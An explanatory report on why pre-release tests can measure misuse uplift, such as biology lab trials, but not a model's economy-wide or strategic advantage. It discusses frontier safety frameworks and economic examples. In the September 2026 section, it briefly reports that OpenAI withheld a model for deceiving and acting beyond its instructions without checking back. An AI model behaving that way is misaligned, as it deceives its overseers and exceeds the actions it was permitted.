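# Why the economic and strategic advantage conferred by AI models is hard to measure before release

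## What pre-release tests decide, and what counts as advantage

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities by training on data. Nobody programs those abilities directly, so when training ends the developer does not know exactly what the model can do and has to test it to find out. Tests run before anyone other than the developer and its chosen testers can use the model are called pre-release evaluations. Their results inform the decision about whether to release the model, and to whom.

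Most of these evaluations check for dangers, such as whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. Governments, employers and competing companies also want to know how much economic and strategic advantage the model will bring to the people who have it, including whether it will replace paid workers, speed up research, or give a company or a state power over others. Testers can tell them much less about this, and better tests would only partly help.

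### From the end of training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes one sequence of pre-release tests, which starts with automated ones. Refusals would hide what a model can do, so the testers use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. They run it at its highest settings and with the best software tools available. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability.

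The scores go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, which can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outside parties. A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the level above, Critical, also needs them during development. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.

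A release threshold is a level of measured capability at which a policy requires safeguards, delay or non-release. Laws can also set such thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies of this kind served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

In September 2026, OpenAI released one model and withheld another. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and launched the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), but OpenAI withheld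 it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Restriction is an option between release and withholding, in which only some people get the model or everyone gets it in stages.

Judging by the reasons OpenAI gave, it based neither decision on how much money or power the model would bring to its users. OpenAI had advertised Astra as state-of-the-art at "professional work", as Ray notes, but the company has no threshold for that skill. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

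A model can also have effects before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model in its own work, often before anyone else can. Developers make large decisions this early too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold.

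### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let users send requests to the model there, or it can publish the weights for download, in which case the model has "open weights."

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. The developer loses these controls over any copy that is downloaded. Whoever has the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove the safety training and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can repair a hosted model for everyone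 at once. With open weights, it can publish a repaired version, but people may not switch to it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can roll back all the existing copies.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal protection offers little practical security once a model's weights are public. It cites Meta's licence for its open-weight models, which prohibited military applications. Military users allegedly used the models anyway.

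A developer has to test different things when it can't reverse a release. When OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, it reasoned that a determined attacker could retrain them and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its staff retrained the larger model as an attacker might, for harmful biological, chemical and cyber work, to see whether it could reach the High level. They also asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology, and concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained one. This second question compares the model with what people already have, and a similar comparison is central to economic and strategic advantage.

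Publishing a model's weights can still be justified. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* opposes open weights for the most capable systems, but acknowledges that open weights allow private and local use and independent auditing, help work on neglected languages, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Instead of releasing the weights to everyone at once, a developer can limit downloads to vetted researchers, or open access in stages and monitor uptake, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes.

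A hosted release is also not fully reversible. Withdrawing a model stops further use of it, but doesn't undo the software customers wrote with it, the research they finished, or their decisions not to fill jobs. The ability to withdraw a model is very useful against misuse because small abuses will probably come to light before large ones, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues. Economic change gives no such clear warning, because a company that adopts a model to cut its costs is using it as the developer hoped.

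### Labor, research and political leverage

"Advantage" covers several things that people measure in different ways, if they can measure them at all.

Labor substitution means using a model to do work that people were paid to do. For example, an insurance company might have a model settle its simple claims and stop hiring claims clerks.

Research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up research, and developers care most about research on AI itself. OpenAI's framework gives the example of moving from one model generation to the next, as from o1 to o3, in four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

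Political leverage is the ability to change what governments, voters or rivals do. It can come from persuasion, military strength or control of something that others depend on. If a country's tax authority relies on a model that a foreign company hosts, the company's government can threaten to have the service cut off. The ability to shut off a hosted model makes its release safer for the world, but it also gives that government power over the tax authority's country.

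A research advantage can turn into a strategic one. Anthropic sets a threshold for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. One reason it gives is that fast progress in these fields could disrupt the global balance of power. On that view, research advances give leverage over rivals fairly quickly. How quickly would depend on factories, armies and the rivals' own laboratories, which a test of the model does not include.

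### What a model can do, what its users gain, and what they gain over others

Much confusion about advantage comes from running these questions together, and an invented case helps to pull them apart.

If a model drafts a commercial lease as well as an experienced lawyer does, that is a fact about its capability. A tester can establish it by having a few lawyers grade sample leases.

Suppose a law firm then buys access to the model. Whether its lawyers finish more leases each week depends on how long they spend checking the model's drafts, whether clients accept them, and whether drafting was the slow part of the job. Uplift is the improvement in the lawyers' performance compared with the same or similar lawyers working without the model. It may be far smaller than the capability suggests, or even zero.

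Now suppose that every other firm in the city buys access in the same week and also becomes 30% faster. The uplift is real, but no firm has gained on any other. Competition may well push fees down until clients get most of the benefit. If one firm had had exclusive access for a year, the same 30% might have let it take a large share of the market. So neither the model's capability nor the size of the uplift is enough to determine the size of the advantage.

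Labor substitution complicates this slightly, because it can have a very large effect on the economy without changing anyone's relative position. If every insurer replaces its claims clerks with AI, no insurer gains an advantage over the others, but the clerks still lose their jobs. Political leverage, by contrast, depends almost entirely on relative position.

Experts also confuse these questions. An early 2026 version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that would compress two years of past progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The two can differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. The company replied that it meant the rate of progress, and it now warns in the policy that doubling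 the input does not necessarily double the progress.

### A difference of degree, with a partial exception

Developers can estimate before release how much a model would help people do specific harmful things, but the economic and strategic advantage it confers appears mostly after release, through adoption.

The misuse that developers worry about is usually the work of one person or a small team, so a tester can approximate it by giving volunteers a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. No comparable test exists for a labor market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by Inside Privacy, reflects this difference by separating risks from malicious use, where someone sets out to do harm, from systemic risks that result from widespread deployment. That deployment has not happened yet when a developer runs its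 pre-release tests.

OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows how a developer can move a risk from pre-release testing to post-release monitoring. Until April 2025, the company tested its models for persuasion against risk thresholds. It then dropped the category, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely instead on its terms of service and on watching for violations once models were in use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a problem may need a societal response and the company still has its own part to do. Mowshowitz has a point, since a developer can still test for persuasion before release. But testing how well a model persuades one listener would not show what happens when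 all sides in an election have it.

The contrast is one of degree, because estimates of misuse are also uncertain. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do, since people keep finding better ways to use models. Trials also don't measure how many people will attempt an attack. Conversely, a test that finds a model unable to do a job at all is decent evidence that the model won't replace workers in that job next month.

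Research acceleration is a partial exception, because the laboratory that builds a model is also one of its first adopters and can observe some of the adoption before release. Anthropic focuses its evaluations of automated research on the field of AI, partly because it finds that field easier to assess than others. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. But when Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed its research threshold, it conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A speed-up inside one AI company is also weak evidence of how much a model would help a drug company or a shipyard.

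### Proxies

Nobody can measure most of the advantage directly before release, so people use proxies, which are quantities they can measure in time and use to predict the ones they cannot. For example, the length of the software tasks that a model can finish is a proxy when someone uses it to predict what will happen to programmers' jobs.

A useful proxy tracks the outcome, so that a higher reading goes with a larger effect, and does so early enough to affect the decision.

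A proxy can be measurable before release without being a reliable guide to the outcome, or the reverse. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model can meet through either of two indicators, contains an example of each. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does the work of a research scientist at a superhuman level. Testers could look for that before release, but they would have to assume that such an agent would speed up progress, and shortages of computing power or slow experiments could prevent it from doing so. The lagging indicator is faster progress itself, sustained for several months at five times the 2024 pace. It measures the outcome directly, but only after the laboratory has had months of acceleration.

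How late a proxy can be measured and still be useful depends on how the model is released. The developer of a hosted model can narrow access or strengthen safeguards in response to a proxy that becomes measurable a few weeks after launch, whereas a developer releasing open weights needs the measurement by the day of publication.

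## How misuse uplift is measured before release

An uplift trial compares volunteers who can use a model with others who cannot, as in a randomized controlled trial of a new drug. Many published trials are in biology, where developers worry that a model could guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus.

### From recruitment to comparison

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025.

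A tester starts by recruiting people who resemble those who might misuse the model. Active Site wanted beginners, so it accepted only adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. It recruited 153 around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and paid them by the hour. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models so that differences in skill with chatbots would matter less.

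Next, the tester assigns people to groups at random. If participants chose their group, the most determined ones might all choose the model, and the effect of their determination would be mistaken for uplift. In Active Site's trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers. The trial gave 77 people the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. A comparison group is necessary because beginners can learn a lot from textbooks and videos, and uplift is only what the model adds to that.

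The task must have a clear end and be safe to set. Active Site used five ordinary laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a common laboratory virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the materials in stock they needed. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Before anyone started, the researchers publicly registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome, so that they could not later choose whichever comparison looked most striking.

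Graders may judge samples differently if they know which ones came from the model group. So participants submitted samples under code names, and the staff mixed samples from both groups before grading them. The participants still knew whether they had a model.

Finally, the researchers divide the success rate in the model group by the success rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means the model doubled people's chances of success. A few lucky participants can shift the ratio a lot, so they also report a range of values that fit the data.

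### What the biology trials found

Active Site found no uplift on its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help people make partial progress. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step, and that group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

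So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that the models didn't help.

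The result was still informative because it differed from the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that several people somewhat lowered their risk estimates afterwards.

Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 beginners answer hard biology questions and do computer-based design work, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so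 the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

Both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The participants and scoring differed, so the two ratios are not directly comparable, but the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. Someone answering a question on a screen can copy down a correct answer, while a beginner in a laboratory also needs steady hands and has to judge whether cells look healthy and notice when the model is wrong. The models often gave Active Site's participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

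Developers have mostly tested written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no uplift trial for the six other developers in its comparison, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's acquisition trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

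Anthropic has since switched to participants with doctorates, because it wants to know whether a model could raise a trained biologist to the level of a world-class specialist. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which 20 molecular biologists wrote reports on novel biological procedures. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had decided in advance that the model would reach its threshold only if some participants also fully succeeded. The graders did not broadly agree that any plan was likely to work, so Anthropic concluded that the model fell short.

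Uplift is a relative measure, so an evaluation can find that a model doubles people's scores and still conclude that it poses no serious danger, because twice a poor score may still be poor. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports an earlier pilot trial, accounts for this by defining "real uplift" as occurring only when the model raises an untrained person's skills enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently.

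### Why a small trial can answer the question

All these trials are small by the standards of medicine or economics, but they can still tell a developer something useful about misuse.

The attackers of concern are individuals or small teams, so each study participant can represent one attacker. Researchers therefore need only a lab bench, some materials and a few dozen people.

Researchers can also specify the harmful outcome. Making a known virus involves a sequence of steps, and an expert can define success at each one, so researchers can set the pass mark before the trial begins. Righetti expects trials of novel weapons design to be much harder, partly because it is difficult to define success for something nobody has done before.

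The effect doesn't depend on wide adoption either. A model that helps one person grow cells does so within days or weeks, whether or not anyone else has the model, and nobody has to retrain a workforce or redesign a company first.

For the most extreme harms, a developer may not need a good estimate of the average effect. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, the company asked ten biologists with doctorates to plan a biological catastrophe. It would have counted even one credible plan as notable if the model had contributed substantially and the results stood out from those of earlier models. The graders found no such plan. An economist estimating a model's effect on wages cannot learn much from the single best participant.

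### Slow trials, stand-in tasks and unusual volunteers

A careful trial takes much longer than a developer usually waits before releasing a model. Righetti says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing training and planning deployment. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. They received GPT-5 partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

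Developers can run shorter trials, but even these take too long to run on the final version of a model before release. Anthropic ran its trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on earlier snapshots, and relied on automated tests to check that each snapshot was about as capable as the finished model.

Righetti argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled people to run them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading set of biology test questions. METR published Righetti's proposal to run large trials perhaps twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, since a worrying result might arrive months late.

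Small groups make the results noisy. In another of Anthropic's trials, biologists wrote a procedure for recovering a difficult virus, and graders counted how many of 18 possible fatal errors it contained. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, so the model itself is unlikely to explain the worse result. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days to finish instead of four, and each group had only ten people. The later comparison group without models had six, few enough for one unusually good or bad biologist to move the average.

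The tasks are also only stand-ins for the harm. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and its participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A written plan is even further removed from the harm. Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between writing a procedure, even one with a perfect score, and carrying it out in a laboratory. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift measured in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

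Real attackers differ from volunteers too. Active Site's participants worked alone for four hours a day, and the rules barred them from studying the subject at home. A committed group might work longer hours, include a trained biologist and spend months learning to get more out of a model, whereas 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. But attackers would also face difficulties that the volunteers did not, such as keeping the work secret. Righetti says it is not yet known whether trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

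Testing experts would address part of this problem, but they are harder to recruit and their abilities vary widely. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay about the Active Site trial, suggests that random assignment would account for the variation if researchers could recruit enough experts, say 100. That is several times as many as Anthropic used in the trials described here.

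These limits matter more as automated tests become less useful. By early 2026 Claude had reached or passed the marks on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that a model was safe. The company relied instead on uplift trials and on red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that most of Anthropic's case for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, depended on such experts and non-experts finding the model's judgment and ideas inadequate. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

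### Measurability as a condition for having a rule

In April 2025, OpenAI made measurability a formal condition for tracking a risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also requires the risk to be plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says it has mature evaluations for the categories it tracks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

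Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy has a threshold for economic or political advantage itself. Labor substitution would probably fail more than one of OpenAI's criteria. The harm is plausible and could be severe, but it is not instantaneous, because employers replace workers over months or years, and it may be remediable, because governments have time to respond. Removing the requirement that a harm be measurable would therefore not be enough for labor substitution to qualify.

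Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) comes closer to addressing strategic advantage. It has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The automated research threshold mentions the global balance of power, but Anthropic evaluates it only through research on AI itself, so the test does not measure shifts in power between states.

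A change in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows how a developer can separate misuse from general usefulness. Under the policy in force in April 2026, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make such weapons. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, because they made such teams more productive in general, but said this was not the risk it had in mind. Under its current policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred) whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

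Correcting for general productivity is sensible when setting a weapons threshold, because otherwise a model that helps everyone write faster would count as a weapons risk. But general productivity is close to what an employer or a finance ministry wants to know about, and this evaluation considered it only to exclude it.

The case for requiring measurability is that staff can't follow a policy of delaying any model that would give its owner too much economic power unless they have some way to recognize such a model. Without a test, a company under commercial pressure can always decide that its latest model falls just short, and outsiders have no result to check. Even a numerical threshold leaves some room for this, because the company can change it. In its trial of virus-recovery procedures, Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 fatal errors would be an important signal. In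 February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles in a real laboratory. Two months later, the group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold. The change may well have been right, but readers can debate it only because Anthropic published the numbers.

The argument against limiting the rules to measurable risks is that a risk can be left out for lack of a test, however large it is. A developer that tracks only what it can measure may also come to treat the remaining risks as someone else's responsibility. This objection applies more to a model's economy-wide effects than to persuasion, which testers can at least partly measure.

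Anthropic's policy instead names the risk first and leaves the test open. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This keeps a risk in the policy even when it is measured badly. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

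How well misuse uplift can be measured also depends on how much work people have put into measuring it. Before Active Site's trial, experts disagreed about how often beginners would succeed without AI, and Righetti thinks somebody should have run such a trial sooner. A developer that required a mature laboratory test before setting a threshold for biological weapons would have had to wait until at least 2025.

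## Why trial results do not predict economy-wide or strategic effects

A developer with enough time and money could also run trials to measure how much faster people do ordinary work, such as writing software or settling insurance claims, with a new model. Even good trials would not reliably predict the model's effect on an industry or a country, because they compare people with and without the model when almost nobody else has it.

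### One participant's gain and everyone's gain

Let Y stand for a participant's result, such as a firm's profit or a worker's wage. Y(1, others 0) is the result of a participant who has the model when nobody else does, and Y(0, others 0) is the result when nobody has it at all. E means the average over participants. A trial before release estimates

E[Y(1, others 0) − Y(0, others 0)].

To predict the effect of full adoption, a forecaster needs a different quantity:

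E[Y(1, others 1) − Y(0, others 0)].

A trial measures how having the model changes a user's result when other people don't have it. The economy-wide effect is the difference between a world where everyone has the model and one where nobody does. The two effects differ by E[Y(1, others 1) − Y(1, others 0)], the average change in a user's result when everyone else gets the model too.

That difference is zero if nobody's result depends on who else has the model, a condition statisticians call "no interference". The condition is reasonable in a trial of a blood pressure drug, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another's blood pressure. It fails in markets, where adopters can change prices and wages for everybody. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of college degrees. If a few more people get one, wages hardly change, but if many more do,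 the extra pay that graduates earn may shrink.

*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) simulates the American economy to estimate how tuition subsidies affect college attendance. With wages held fixed, a $500 increase in the subsidy raised attendance by 5.3%. When wages could adjust, attendance rose by only 0.46%, because additional graduates pushed down graduate pay and students who foresaw this had less reason to enroll. A forecast based on how individuals respond to tuition would have been more than ten times too high.

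The simulated subsidy also affected people who never went to college. A much larger subsidy of $5,000 raised their lifetime earnings by about $9,500 because their kind of labor became scarcer, but the taxes that paid for the subsidy cancelled the gain. Trials usually assume that an intervention does not affect the people who do not receive it, and this assumption fails when the whole economy changes.

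### Ten firms with the same cost saving

Suppose ten firms make the same product. Each spends 100 to make a unit and sells it for 110, which leaves a margin of 10. In a trial at one of the firms, a new AI model cuts the cost of a unit by 20.

If only that firm has the model, its cost per unit falls to 80 while its price stays at 110, so its margin rises from 10 to 30.

If all ten firms have the model, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others. Competition pushes the price down to 90, where the margin is back at 10. The firms earn what they earned before, and buyers save 20 on each unit.

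If the model's supplier charges every firm 15 per unit, each firm's cost is 95 and competition brings the price down to 105. The firms still earn 10 per unit. The supplier collects 15 of the saving, and buyers get the remaining 5.

| Who has the model | Unit cost | Price | Firm's margin | Buyers' gain | Supplier's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One firm, free | 80 | 110 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
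| All ten, free | 80 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| All ten, at 15 per unit | 95 | 105 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The trial result is the same in all three cases with the model. If Y is a firm's margin, the trial estimates a gain of 20, but full adoption produces no gain.

If the trial is accurate, the firms can make each unit with 20 less of other resources, and somebody benefits. But the trial doesn't show how the firms, their customers and the supplier divide the benefit.

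The advantage can also be much larger than the trial suggests. A firm with exclusive access could lower its price to 99, which no rival could match without selling below cost. If it could supply the whole market, it would sell ten times as many units at a profit of 19 each, and its total profit would be more than six times what it would make by keeping its price at 110.

A firm can also need the model to keep up with competitors without ending up better off. Once nine firms sell for 90, the tenth loses 10 on every unit if its cost is still 100. Adopting the model cuts that cost to 80 and gives it a margin of 10. A researcher comparing adopters with non-adopters in that market would again find a gain of 20 per unit, although no firm earns more than it did before the model existed.

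*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports measurable gains from field experiments in online retail, but warns that the effects may differ once competing platforms deploy similar tools.

One remedy is to randomize whole markets instead of individuals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing units of randomization that match the way participants affect one another. This can work where markets are separate. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) mentions an experiment in which researchers gave food subsidies to whole villages and found that prices changed in some remote ones. Software firms and law firms compete across much larger areas, so they have few separate markets to randomize. An experimenter would also have to give the model to everyone in a market, which is already a release.

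### Investment that comes before the gain

The ten firms got their saving immediately, but most real firms have to spend on training, data, equipment and reorganization before they benefit from a technology. Economists call this spending complementary investment.

The best-known historical case is the electrification of factories. Factories began adopting electric power in the nineteenth century, but *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes about three decades in which American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labor used. Between 1919 and 1929, the rate was more than 5% a year.

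Early adopters often added electric motors to the factories they already had. Each motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines, so the old layout largely survived. The bigger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts and belts, owners could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest of the plant. But it didn't pay to scrap a factory that still worked, and many owners waited until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

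An engineer testing a motor in 1900 could have measured its power and fuel consumption accurately, but those measurements would not have shown how much a rearranged factory would be worth. David and Wright also think that electricity explains only part of the surge. The price of power had fallen, and after mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to reorganize work. The engineer's tests could not have predicted the change in immigration law that contributed to these higher wages.

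*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how complementary investment can even make a useful technology look harmful at first. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as the growth in output minus the growth in capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose a company takes 10 of its 100 employees off their normal work for a year to redesign its order system around AI. It pays the same wages but produces about 10% less, so its measured productivity falls by about 10%. The new system is a valuable asset, but the statistics don't count it as output.

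When the new system begins to raise the company's output, no recorded investment explains the increase, so the statistics overstate productivity growth. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimated that, after adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

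In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, who also co-founded an AI consulting firm, argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase of AI into a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. One good year is weak evidence, because productivity growth varies for many reasons. The J-curve is also hard to refute with aggregate figures alone, since its defenders can read low growth as investment and high growth as harvest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to address this by inferring hidden investment from the stock market. If a company's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they attribute the difference to assets missing from its accounts. This method is less convincing when share prices also reflect hopes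 about AI that may turn out to be wrong.

Firms are at very different stages of this process. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, which found that more than half of the firms had already invested in AI, while many smaller ones were only beginning. The economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that work AI does not assist may even take longer if a firm hasn't reorganized to use the model's output.

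AI may affect the economy sooner than electricity did. A firm can subscribe to a model without building a new factory, and the model can do some of the reorganizing, for instance by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records. A developer cannot measure the time saved by testing the model alone, because the delay also depends on the firm's old software, its managers and its contracts.

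### Advantages that disappear when rivals catch up

Some advantages are relative by definition. An investment fund earns an excess return only by outperforming the market, and it cannot do that with information that every other fund uses equally well.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that GPT-4's scores predicted how share prices would drift after news, especially bad news and news about small companies. Returns from trading on such predictions fell as more investors adopted language models, which is consistent with prices adjusting to news more efficiently.

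*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) develops a theory of how investors lose the advantage they gain from AI. Investors using AI draw on much the same data, make similar predictions and, by trading on them, remove the pricing errors they wanted to exploit. They respond by buying more data and computing power, which makes their excess returns shrink faster. In equilibrium, they keep spending on AI but earn no excess return as a group. This result depends on the theory's assumptions, and real funds with private data might keep an advantage for longer.

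The length of a lead can matter more than its initial size. In the ten-firm example, suppose the firm with exclusive access sells 1,000 units a month. Its additional margin of 20 per unit is worth 480,000 if it keeps exclusive access for two years, but only 60,000 if its rivals get an equally good model after three months. To predict which will happen, the developer has to guess when other laboratories will release their models. Forecasting one state's lead over another requires a similar guess.

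### Uses that people discover after release

Trials before release cover the uses that a limited group of testers has thought of, while far more people try the model on their own problems and build tools around it once it is released.

David and Wright quote the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's observation that most general purpose technologies open up opportunities without offering complete solutions. Users of microelectronics, for example, add their own technical advances around the chip. Electric power followed the same pattern. Power delivered by wire suited assembly lines better than power delivered by shafts, but Ford's assembly line did not reach its full form until just before the First World War. It spread widely in the 1920s, partly because Ford openly promoted the method. Nobody could have included assembly lines in a test of the first electric motors.

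Discoveries can also lower expectations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Alexander Kleiner, who left academic robotics for the robot maker iRobot. Kleiner noticed that most published research results came from a handful of environments, while the company's robots had to work in millions of different homes. Similarly, a model that handles sample insurance claims well may do badly with a real insurer's incomplete records.

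OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound when it assesses misuse. This approach is much less useful to a labor ministry, which needs to know which jobs a model will affect and roughly how many.

### Workers and firms that change their behavior

In April 2023, the online labor platform Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click. A test before launch would probably have gone well. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzed more than five million applications and found that access to the tool made workers' letters match job posts more closely. Access also raised their chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although that estimate is not robust.

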